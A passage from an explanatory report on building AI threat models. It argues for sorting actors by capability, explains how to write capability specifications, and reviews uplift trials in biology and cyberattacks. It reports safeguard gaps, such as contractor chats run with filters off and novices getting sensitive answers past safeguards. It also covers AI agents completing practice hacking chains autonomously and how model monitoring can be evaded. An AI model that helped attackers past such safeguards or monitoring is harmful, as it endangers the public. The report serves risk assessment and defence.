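PhDs are only 13 percent of the capable people now but would account for about 70 percent of the attempts. With AI, their share of attempts falls to less than a fifth. The number of capable people rises more than ninefold, and attempts rise about eightfold. If the AI made nobody more willing, attempts would rise less than fivefold, because most of the newly capable people come from groups less likely to try.

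Counting people can therefore understate the danger from a small group of experts and, once a skill spreads, overstate the danger from each additional person. An analyst also needs at least a rough estimate of each group's willingness to cause harm, and all of these estimates are guesses. Righetti says this part of the model depends especially on subjective judgment.

### What capability leaves out

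Capability alone is not enough to estimate the likelihood of an attack. If each of 30,000 capable virologists has a one in ten million chance of being willing to start a pandemic, there is a 99.7 percent chance that none of them is. A category defined purely by capability would then almost certainly consist entirely of innocent people, many of whom work on vaccines. Treating them all as suspects would be unjust and might drive away people needed to defend against a pandemic.

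Security analysts have long assessed threats by considering both an adversary's intent and capability. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* bases its classification of bioterrorism on this standard view. The approach needs evidence about intent, which is scarce. The database used in *Going Viral* listed 107 bioterrorist incidents as of 2017, and the paper calls the record "relatively meager".

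Motive also determines how many capable actors it takes to make a situation dangerous. Bostrom observes that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would be no great cause for alarm if only one in a million such actors would choose to. But if each fears that a rival will strike first, ordinary self-interest may lead any of them to attack. A record of motives should therefore include such pressures on normal people, as well as hatred and delusion.

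Knowing an actor's capability isn't enough to identify a suitable deterrent either. Two virologists may have the same training and laboratory access, but one may fear prison while the other is ready to die, and an analyst can't tell which is which from their skills.

These objections show that capability alone doesn't fully account for risk, but they don't justify defining the category by actor type. The label "terrorist" doesn't indicate how likely harm is either, and it groups financiers who fear prison with bombers who don't.

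### A rival ranking by preferences, willingness and resources

A rival framework ranks actors by their preferences, willingness and resources. Preferences are the outcomes an actor wants and how close those outcomes come to catastrophe. Willingness is the actor's readiness to take extreme action to achieve those outcomes. Resources are the talent, money and AI components the actor could use.

The framework usefully separates people who only hold extreme views from those who act on them, so VHEMT would rank far below Islamic State. It also includes actors who don't want a catastrophe but want something that would make one more likely, such as a government determined to win a war.

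However, two of its three factors, preferences and willingness, are the hardest for outsiders to observe. Combining all three into one ranking can also hide important differences between actors. Suppose an analyst scores each factor from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores. A doomsday cult might get 10 for preferences, 9 for willingness and 1 for resources, for a total of 90. A military power might get 3, 3 and 10, which is also 90. The cult can do nothing for now, while the military power could kill millions in a war it never wanted. If the cult stole a powerful AI model that raised its resources score to 5, its total would rise to 450. Resources can change faster than the other two factors, so even this ranking depends on tracking capability.

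Ngo proposes another alternative, the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a lawbreaking corporation. Ngo thinks it usually doesn't matter whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. He sorts these coalitions by scale, which is close to sorting them by capability. But the definition still depends on motive, so it would exclude a loner who wants everyone dead but doesn't want power.

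### Capability for membership, motive for likelihood

The best answer to the objections is to use capability and motive for different purposes. The analyst uses capability to decide who is in the category, and records motive separately to estimate how likely an attack is and which deterrents might work. The table applies this rule to the ability to start a pandemic.

| Actor | Able to do it? | In the category? | What the record of motive adds |
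|---|---|---|---|
| A student with a grudge and no laboratory skills | No | No | A reason to check again when better tools appear |
| A virologist who has threatened colleagues | Yes | Yes | An attack is likelier than usual, and threats may fail if the virologist is ready to die |
| A careful vaccine laboratory | Yes | Yes | A deliberate attack is very unlikely, so inspections matter more than threats |
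| A state weapons program | Yes | Yes | Rulers who want to stay in power have reason to fear retaliation |

It would be absurd to call the vaccine laboratory a "rogue actor", so a threat model that follows this rule should name the category after the ability, such as "actors able to start a pandemic". The record of motive should distinguish an actor's aim from the reason behind it, since *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* treats these as largely separate. The entries for capability and motive both need dates because they can become outdated. A leaked AI model could make the student capable within a day, and the virologist's colleagues may have had nothing to report a year earlier.

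## How to write a capability specification

A category such as "actors able to start a pandemic" is useful only if two analysts would put the same people in it. To make that more likely, an analyst can write a capability specification, which describes an actor's skill, size, money, time and access, and the harm it could cause, without mentioning its name or motive. A first draft might describe five people with undergraduate computing skills, $100,000, six months, access to public models and no insider, who could cut off electricity to a million people for a week.

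That is already better than "rogue actors", but it has gaps. The draft doesn't state how long the five can avoid discovery, what the AI would do for them, or what evidence would prove the analyst wrong. "Public model access" also turns out to cover two very different situations. The analyst can close these gaps in six steps:

1. Fix the harm threshold.
2. State the skill, number of people, money and time.
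3. State the access to AI models, materials and insiders.
4. State how long the actor can stay hidden.
5. Name the step that AI would supply.
6. Name the observations that would show the specification is wrong.

### Fix the harm threshold first

A capability specification starts with the harm, because the harm determines which resources matter. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization is the death of 15 percent of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today) or a deep and lasting economic collapse. He chose it to ask when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures such as a large increase in surveillance. Someone making a different decision needs a different threshold. An electricity regulator, for example, has good reason to plan for a power cut that affects a million people, though that is only about one person in 8,000 worldwide.

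Bostrom also points out that the more damage a single attack does, the harder the attack can be to carry out while still threatening civilization. In the "very easy nukes" thought experiment, anyone could make a thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky device of a few kilotons. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team works for a year on a germ that could kill billions after a single release. The table illustrates this relation with assumed death tolls, which are not Bostrom's.

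| Scenario | Effort per attack | Assumed deaths per attack | Attacks needed to kill 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | One person, an afternoon | 5 million | 240 |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five people, a year | 50,000 | 24,000 |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five people, a year | At least 1.2 billion | 1 |

On these figures, devastating civilization would take five people with the germ but 120,000 with the small bombs, all working for a year without the police stopping them. Bostrom concludes that "moderately easy nukes" might not quite threaten civilization, but that civilization would probably last only a few years under "moderately easy bio-doom". The bomb-making team and the germ-making team have the same skill, size and time, so without a harm threshold their specifications would be identical.

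A lower threshold of harm can include actors that a higher one excludes. Bostrom thinks "moderately easy nukes" would substantially increase the danger from a rich terrorist organization such as Aum Shinrikyo. A government that wanted to avoid losing even one city center would therefore include the five bomb-builders, although they don't endanger civilization.

The threshold also needs to specify exactly what is being measured. If 900,000 people lost power for ten days, the total would be 9 million person-days, more than the 7 million in the draft, but fewer than a million people would be affected. Either measure is defensible, but the analyst has to choose one. "At least a million people, each without power for seven days in a row" is easy to check against records of past power cuts.

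The word "could" also needs a probability. When RAND asked experts how feasible various attacks on AI companies were, it defined feasibility as the likelihood that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with ordinary security. The power-cut specification can likewise require, for example, a 10 percent chance of success in one attempt against a grid with ordinary security.

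Naming the defenses matters because what an attacker can do depends partly on the target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that experts considered some attacks feasible even for the weakest attackers, mainly because defenders expose passwords or set up their systems badly. For example, a group of five people might be able to cause a long power cut on a neglected grid even if they could do nothing to a well-run one.

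### State skill, people, money and time

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to stop attackers from stealing a model's trained parameters, has one of the most detailed scales available, with five levels of operational capacity (OC) for sorting attacks. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same levels to the theft of research ideas.

| Level | People | Skill | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with |
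|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | "some limited professional expertise in information security" | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | 1 | "broadly capable in information security" | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | 10 | "experienced professionals in information security" | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; insiders with fewer resources also count |
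| OC4 | 100 | "experience in a variety of relevant professions" | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5 | 1,000 | "years ahead of the (public) state of the art" | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure developed over decades |

Each level also has a title naming a type of actor, such as "Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats" for OC3. RAND tells readers to treat the titles as examples and the definitions as binding, which is a good rule for any specification. The levels still rely partly on types, because OC4 and OC5 require state resources. A criminal syndicate with 100 skilled employees and $10 million, but no government behind it, doesn't fit any level neatly. Listing what the state provides, such as protection from prosecution and the ability to intercept communications, would be more precise.

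The OC levels describe operations. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 for a few top priorities. An analyst should likewise state how much an actor would spend on one attack. The October 2026 theft from Binance, which the FBI blames on North Korea, suggests how much the country can afford to spend, but not how much it would spend on a particular target.

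The five people in the draft specification don't fit a single level. Their six months match OC3. Their $100,000 is ten times the OC2 budget and a tenth of the OC3 budget, and their team size also falls between the two levels. Their skill is probably OC1 at best, since an undergraduate computing course need not include professional security work, and they start with nothing. RAND acknowledges that combining these factors into one scale is a simplification, and suggests choosing the level that fits best and adjusting for the differences. That may be enough for choosing a security standard, but a specification should keep the factors separate so that an analyst can change one without changing the rest.

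The specification should state what the budget covers. $100,000 spread over five people and six months is about $3,300 per person per month. If that has to cover rent and food, there may be almost nothing left for the project. If the members have jobs or live with their parents, they can spend nearly all of it on equipment, but those with jobs will have less time for the project.

For states, the usual mistake is to overestimate the cost of an attack. RAND notes that analysts often judge an attack's difficulty by its full cost, including the cost of developing the tools. A state that already has reusable tools pays far less for each additional attack.

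### How Anthropic's wording changed in 2026

AI companies describe actors in their safety policies because they have to decide whom a model might help. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on July 8. The table compares its wording with the February version's.

| Threshold | Version | Actor | Harm |
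|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | February and July | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| New chemical or biological weapons | February | "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" |
| New chemical or biological weapons | July | "a well-resourced team" | "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" |
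| Automated research in key fields | February and July | Any user or team, "including those backed by top-tier states", and malicious insiders | "catastrophic harm" |

The earlier phrase in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", was vague. A moderate budget could mean $50,000 or $5 million, and a team might count as expert-backed because one member had a doctorate. A footnote in July's version defines a well-resourced team as, for example, one with "millions of dollars available" and support from people with recent PhDs from leading programs. The footnote still doesn't state how many people are on the team or how much time they have, but an evaluator could plausibly recruit such a team.

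Anthropic's May revision made the threshold easier to reach in two ways and harder in another. The weapon now only has to be as bad as COVID-19, and the team the model helps is already rich. But the model must now substitute for a scarce specialist, whereas February's version required only that it "significantly help" the team. Anthropic said the revision was meant to follow more closely the threat it was worried about.

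The policy still relies on types of actor in places. "Threat actors" implies bad intentions, and "backed by top-tier states" identifies a sponsor but not what it provides. Read literally, the policy may also be unclear about whether a careless vaccine laboratory counts, since it could have the money and the PhDs but isn't trying to make a weapon.

### State access to models, materials and insiders

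A group with little money can do a great deal of damage if one of its members works for the target. RAND's OC3 category includes both ten experienced outsiders with $1 million and a disgruntled senior researcher acting alone. RAND put them together because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the defenses only partly overlap. That grouping is adequate for a company setting its security budget, but a threat model should list the two separately, because better protection against outside hackers won't stop someone who already has a password.

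Small changes in how a company describes insiders can change which threats its security standards cover. Before May 2025, one of Anthropic's standards explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. That month, Anthropic changed it to exclude insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised. Its current policy recommends that the industry adopt much broader protection for AI that could automate research, with controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO".

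Access to AI models also comes in degrees. NTIA, a US government agency that studied openly released models, notes that a developer might give a model's weights to vetted researchers but not to the public, or release parts of a system gradually. Anthropic lets some trusted customers use its models without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

People who work for a developer may have yet another kind of access. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports on an 11-month gap in the company's safeguards. A specification that listed these contractors as ordinary users would have misstated what the model could do for them.

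The specification should therefore state how the actor gets access to the model: through a public service with safeguards, an account with exemptions, a developer's internal tools, downloaded weights or stolen weights. It should also state which materials the actor can obtain without anyone checking. The group in the draft has ordinary computers and no specialized grid equipment.

### State how long the actor can stay hidden

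Six months of savings won't help a group that the police find in the second month. If the chance of discovery is d each month, and each month is independent of the others, the chance of staying hidden for m months is

(1 − d)^m

A group with a 10 percent chance of being discovered each month has a 53 percent chance of remaining undiscovered for six months, but only an 8 percent chance over two years. AI could therefore make a group much harder to stop by shortening its project, even if it didn't help the group hide.

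The monthly risk of discovery varies widely between actors. RAND found that most advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced, patient intruders often working for states, stay inside a victim's systems for years before anyone discovers them. Discovery may hardly limit the time available to such intruders, but it may be the main limit for amateurs, who make mistakes and may have friends or relatives who notice what they are doing. Adding people to a project speeds up the work but also increases the risk that someone will talk.

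The analyst should also define what counts as discovery. If a company notices suspicious activity and only closes the account, the group may open another. If the company tells the police and they arrest the group, the project ends.

### Name the step AI would supply

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes a method for judging whether an AI system is likely to be misused for a particular purpose. The researcher lists the skills the harmful task requires, defines what would count as the system doing the task, and then tries to get the system to do it. The list matters because an AI that supplies one missing skill won't enable a group to do the task if the group still lacks two others.

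Anthropic's current threshold for new biological and chemical weapons does this fairly well. The missing ingredient is the expertise of a few hundred world-leading specialists. To meet the threshold, a model has to replace such a specialist throughout the project, which the policy divides into "agent design, verification and validation, formulation, and dissemination". A model that helped only with design would not meet it.

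The policy also sets a baseline by comparing the team with one in a world where the best AI models were those of 2023. A baseline is necessary because AI's contribution is usually measured as uplift, which is how much better an actor performs a harmful task with AI than with the other tools available to it. If those tools include last year's model, the measured uplift may stay small while the danger grows. Suppose a team has a 5 percent chance of success without AI, and four successive models each add 5 percentage points. Each model's uplift over the previous one is only 5 points, but the team's chance of success has risen to 25 percent.

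The five people in the draft can write software but know little about how a power grid works. AI would supply a grid specialist's knowledge, and the baseline could be textbooks, search engines and 2023 AI models.

### Say what would show the specification is wrong

Goldstein and Sastry divide the evidence into three stages: plausibility (whether the AI system can do the harmful task at all), performance (how well it does the task), and observed use (whether people use it that way). An analyst can write down in advance what result at each stage would change the specification.

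| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Teams like the one described all fail on a replica of the grid | The actor needs more skill, money, time or access |
| Two people succeed in a month | Far more people have this ability than the specification implies |
| Teams without AI succeed just as often | AI does not supply the missing step |
| A poorer or less skilled group causes such a power cut | The stated resources are too high |

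A model's failure at a task is the easiest result to misread, because the tester may not have found the right way to ask. Goldstein and Sastry describe this as a "capability elicitation problem" and cite a study in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's answers. They suggest a safety margin, under which a model that nearly succeeds at a task counts as able to do it if further training or better tools could plausibly make up the difference.

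A lack of known cases is also weak evidence, because people who misuse AI try to hide it. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### A terrorist cell and a hobby group with the same specification

After all six steps, the draft has become longer but much easier to check.

| Item | Specification, December 2026 |
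|---|---|
| Harm | At least a million people without power for seven days in a row |
| Meaning of "able" | At least a 10 percent chance of success in one attempt against a grid with ordinary security |
| People and skill | Five people who have completed an undergraduate computing degree, with no professional security or grid experience |
| Money and time | $100,000, not including living costs, and six months of full-time work |
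| Model access | A public service with its normal safeguards and monitoring |
| Materials and insiders | Ordinary computers, no specialized grid equipment and no insider |
| Time hidden | At least six months |
| Step AI would supply | A grid specialist's knowledge |
| Evidence against | Any of the four observations in the previous table |

Suppose five computing graduates form a terrorist cell to frighten the public into changing a government's policy. Five of their former classmates, who break into difficult systems for fun, want to see whether they can get into the grid's computers and are sure they can stop before anything goes wrong. Both groups fit the specification if they have the same money, time and access.

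The difference between the hobbyists and the cell belongs in the record of motive. The hobbyists are imprudent actors who probably fear prison and might give up if an official explained the danger. The cell knows the danger and wants the harm, so persuasion is unlikely to work, although its members may still fear capture.

Motive can also affect the entries. The hobbyists might boast about their progress online, which would shorten the time they could stay hidden. If they caused a power cut by accident, they might tell the grid operator what they had done, and engineers might restore the power within days. The cell would keep quiet about both. An analyst who knows which group is involved should adjust the estimates, but the general specification has to cover both groups.

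### What changes with an open-weight model

The draft's "public model access" could mean using an online service that the developer monitors or running an open-weight model on the group's own computers. Whether the group belongs in the category can depend on which meaning is intended.

Suppose the work takes six months. Each month, the police or an acquaintance has a 5 percent chance of discovering the group, and if the group uses the monitored service, the company has a separate 20 percent chance of noticing. The group's chance of staying hidden for a month on the service is then 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, and for all six months it is 0.76^6, or 19 percent. With the open-weight model, the six-month chance is 0.95^6, or 74 percent. If the group then has a 30 percent chance of succeeding, its overall chance is 6 percent with the service and 22 percent with the open-weight model.

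| Model | Stays hidden for six months | Succeeds if hidden | Overall chance | Meets the 10 percent threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored service, and being noticed ends the project | 19% | 30% | 6% | No |
| Monitored service, but the group gets back on half the time | 39% | 30% | 12% | Yes |
| Open-weight model, equally good | 74% | 30% | 22% | Yes |
| Open-weight model, half as useful | 74% | 15% | 11% | Yes |

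The probabilities are invented, but many other values would give the same pattern. An open-weight model can be considerably worse than the monitored one and still be more useful to the group, because nobody monitors how the group uses it. The second row shows that monitoring is much less effective if the company only closes accounts and the group can return without losing any time.

Other entries change too. The group has to spend some of its $100,000 on computers powerful enough to run the model. It can also train the model further, which Goldstein and Sastry note can make a system noticeably more capable. A monitored service might refuse to supply the grid knowledge, which would make the group's chance of success lower than the table's first two rows suggest. The analyst should therefore write two specifications, one for each kind of access.

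### Common errors

Vague skill terms are probably the most common problem. "Semi-skilled" works in Bostrom's thought experiments, but an evaluator couldn't use it to recruit volunteers. Anthropic's "undergraduate STEM degrees" is clearer, but it covers both a microbiologist and a civil engineer, who would bring very different knowledge to a biological project. A better entry names the courses someone has completed or the jobs they have held, and the tasks they can do without help.

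Skill terms also go out of date. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills. A phrase like "sophisticated attacker" used to describe both the person and the attack, but may now describe only the attack. An analyst therefore can't safely conclude from a complex intrusion that an expert was behind it.

Some thresholds are too low to test realistically. Suppose an analyst defines "able" as a 1 percent chance of success, and evaluators want to show that a certain kind of team falls below it. Even if every team fails, they would have to test 299 teams to rule out a 1 percent success rate with 95 percent confidence, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. With five people per team, that means nearly 1,500 volunteers working for six months. A 10 percent threshold needs only 29 teams, which is expensive but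 conceivable.

Other thresholds are hard to test because nobody has settled what to measure. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In February 2026, it said that ruling out that a model had passed its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

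A new definition later that month didn't solve the problem. It described a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress or merely doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic explained in April that it meant the pace of progress, and the current policy gives an example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined growth is ninefold. Doubling the pace would then produce two years' growth in one year, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

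Fixing an actor's resources at today's prices is a harder mistake to notice, because the specification can be right when the analyst writes it and wrong a year later. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a level of performance that costs $1 million in computing today would cost $100,000 in about 27 months, even if hardware got no cheaper, and a group with only $100,000 could then afford it.

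The trend may not continue, and it applies only to computing. Laboratory supplies, rent and bribes may get more expensive. It is therefore better to divide the budget into computing and everything else, state what each part can buy, and date both. If the halving continues, the computing entry will be off by a factor of two after eight months, so an annual review would be too infrequent.

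## Checking the specification against trials and real cases

In a capability specification, the step that AI would supply is often the hardest entry to get right. Researchers can check it with an uplift trial, in which volunteers attempt part of a harmful task, or a harmless substitute, with and without AI. Real attacks that used AI provide another kind of evidence. The attackers chose their own goals and tools, but nobody can rerun the attacks without AI.

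### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the actor they are worried about, such as students with no laboratory experience, and decide at random who gets AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or determined than people who don't. Usually everyone can search the internet, and ideally the graders don't know who had AI.

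Researchers report the results in several ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed without AI and 20 of 100 succeed with it. The difference is 10 percentage points, and the ratio of the success rates is 2. The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, rise from 10/90 to 20/80, so the odds ratio is 2.25. When success is common, the odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the success rates. If AI raised the success rate from 50 to 80 percent, the ratio of the rates would be 1.6 but the odds ratio would be 4.

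A trial also covers only part of an attack. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use written plans, harmless organisms or isolated computers. They generally supply equipment that an attacker would have to buy without attracting attention. Volunteers also go home each day and don't have to hide from the police.

### RAND's planning exercise of 2024

One of the first large tests covered only the planning stage. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had three-person teams play attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had an AI language model as well as the internet. Each member could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks, and experts then scored the plans for feasibility.

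The plans made with AI scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale, according to AI CERTs, with a p-value of 0.64. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 64 percent of the time. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack, but with only about a dozen teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

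### Novices in a laboratory

A good plan is of little use to someone who can't do the laboratory work. Much laboratory skill is tacit, so people learn it by practice and find it hard to write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit skill as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. His success shows that a determined person can learn difficult chemistry, but Danzig, writing about Aum Shinrikyo, argued that biology takes more practice than chemistry.

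Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the barrier directly. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory to teach themselves, without an instructor, techniques used in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that doesn't cause disease. Half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests.

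The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, and its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With the internet group's rate held at 6.6 percent, this interval corresponds to a completion rate with AI of about 1.6 to 17 percent. The result is therefore consistent with AI hindering people, having no effect or helping a good deal.

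The top of the interval is slightly more than 10 percentage points above the internet group's rate. So the trial doesn't quite rule out an effect as large as the 10 percent threshold that Righetti, one of its senior authors, had earlier proposed, even though the trial's tasks were simpler.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. On the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 percent of the internet group. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 63 percent, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves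 less weight than the main measure.

The participants' records suggest why AI didn't help more. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a novice can't easily recognize such errors. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it.

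The trial's organizers had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people did that the trial was too small to detect an AI effect reliably. It had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting one that doubled the odds of success.

One of the organizers, writing for the testing organization METR (2026), calls the result reassuring compared with what most experts had forecast, but warns that trials like this might underestimate AI's usefulness in the real world. People can take months to learn to use a new model well, and other companies may build tools that make it more useful. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so companies are unlikely to repeat it for every release.

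### Novices at a computer

Effects have been much larger on written tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience questions and design problems from eight sets of tests. Participants had up to 13 hours for some of the problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

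That is a big improvement from a low base. A critical review, *Novice Uplift?*, puts average accuracy at 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it, which means the novices usually got the answer wrong even with AI. The ratio of these rounded figures is 3.4, so the published ratio presumably involves a statistical adjustment.

Novices with AI beat experts without AI on three of the four tests where Zhang and colleagues could compare them. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices may have had longer. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices sometimes ignored or spoiled good answers. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

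The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a similar effect on a narrower task. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus by 4.7 (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as making success "almost five times more likely", which would be roughly right only if success without AI were very rare. An odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 34 percent of people succeeded with AI if 10 percent succeeded without it, or 82 percent if half succeeded without it.

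Transformer also quotes AISI as finding internally that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. That seems more worrying than the Boston result, but without a published comparison group and success rates, an analyst can't tell whether the two findings conflict.

The written and laboratory results are compatible, because a novice can copy a good protocol from a chatbot in minutes and still contaminate the cells. For a threat model, the written trials are good evidence that AI can supply knowledge, but the laboratory trial is better evidence about whether a novice can use it.

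### Specialists and well-funded teams

Companies' specifications include actors other than novices, and some of them may be more dangerous users of AI. In 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs wrote plans for catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with AI earned 64 percent of the available points, compared with 37 percent for those with only the internet. The trial had 33 participants, and the graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

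This is closer to the specialist teams in Anthropic's safety policy, but it leaves out laboratory work. METR explains that testing experts in the lab would be harder than testing novices, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. Such a trial could also produce hazardous knowledge.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that evaluations showed Anthropic's 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous biological research. Anthropic concedes that it can no longer give that assurance for its current models, for which it considers the evidence uncertain. An analyst shouldn't treat this uncertainty as a finding that the models have crossed the threshold.

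### A cyber result that was soon out of date

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the computer-security equivalent of the laboratory trial. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of different skill levels, half of them using AI, tried to break into practice systems. The challenges formed three chains, each representing a complete attack.

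Overall, AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed the chains. On the easiest chain, it raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of those participants needed at least three follow-up attempts.

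RAND published these results on May 28, 2026. Four weeks later it published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which reports a test of Claude Code on the same challenges. Claude Code is a tool that lets an AI model write and run programs by itself. Using it, Sonnet and Opus 4.6 solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process got stuck.

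The human participants had used 2025 chatbots for up to eight hours, and had to understand the advice, type the commands and work out what had gone wrong. The later models did all this themselves, so the user's skill hardly mattered. A specification based on the first study would have been badly out of date by the time the study appeared.

Practice systems are still easier to break into than real ones. Nobody was defending the practice systems used here, and Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests against defenders who can detect an intruder and respond. But they think it's reasonable to assume that unskilled people can now, or soon will, break into many systems whose owners haven't installed security updates.

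### How far ahead was Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations in April 2026, and the model raised the question of how much further AI's cyber ability had jumped. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes vulnerability discovery, which is finding a weakness in software, from exploit development, which is turning a known weakness into a working attack.

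Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some public skepticism about Mythos seems to have come from comparing GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, or from using tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

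The evidence on discovery is harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and an older model with the same funding might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, got just one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from the model.

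These tests measure a model's ability and include no human user for comparison. They help assess the step that AI would supply, but an analyst still has to check whether the actor in the specification could get access to the model. In April 2026, five computing graduates with a public account could not get access to Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, which are closer to a whole operation than most of the tests in the index.

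### What each study leaves untested

None of the studies tests a group like the five graduates who want to cause a week-long power cut. The cyber trial comes closest, but its participants had hours instead of months, and their targets weren't power grids. The follow-up is a good reason to lower the skill entry in the specification, since an AI agent may now supply ordinary hacking skills as well as a grid specialist's knowledge. But it doesn't show that the group could keep a million people without power while engineers tried to restore it.

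| Study | Actor tested | Time allowed | Main parts of an attack left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Three-person teams with a mix of skills | 80 hours per person | Everything after the plan |
| Hong and colleagues | Individuals new to laboratory work | About 156 hours | Getting materials, setting up a laboratory, joining the tasks together |
| Zhang and colleagues | Individuals with little biology experience | Up to 13 hours per task | All physical work |
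| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices and technical users with chatbots | Eight hours | Long preparation, active defenders |
| Sperisen and colleagues | AI agents with a minimal human overseer | No more than an hour was needed per challenge | Active defenders |

Secrecy also affects the time entry, since an attacker might need several months to do what a volunteer does in eight weeks.

### Low-skilled hackers outside the laboratory

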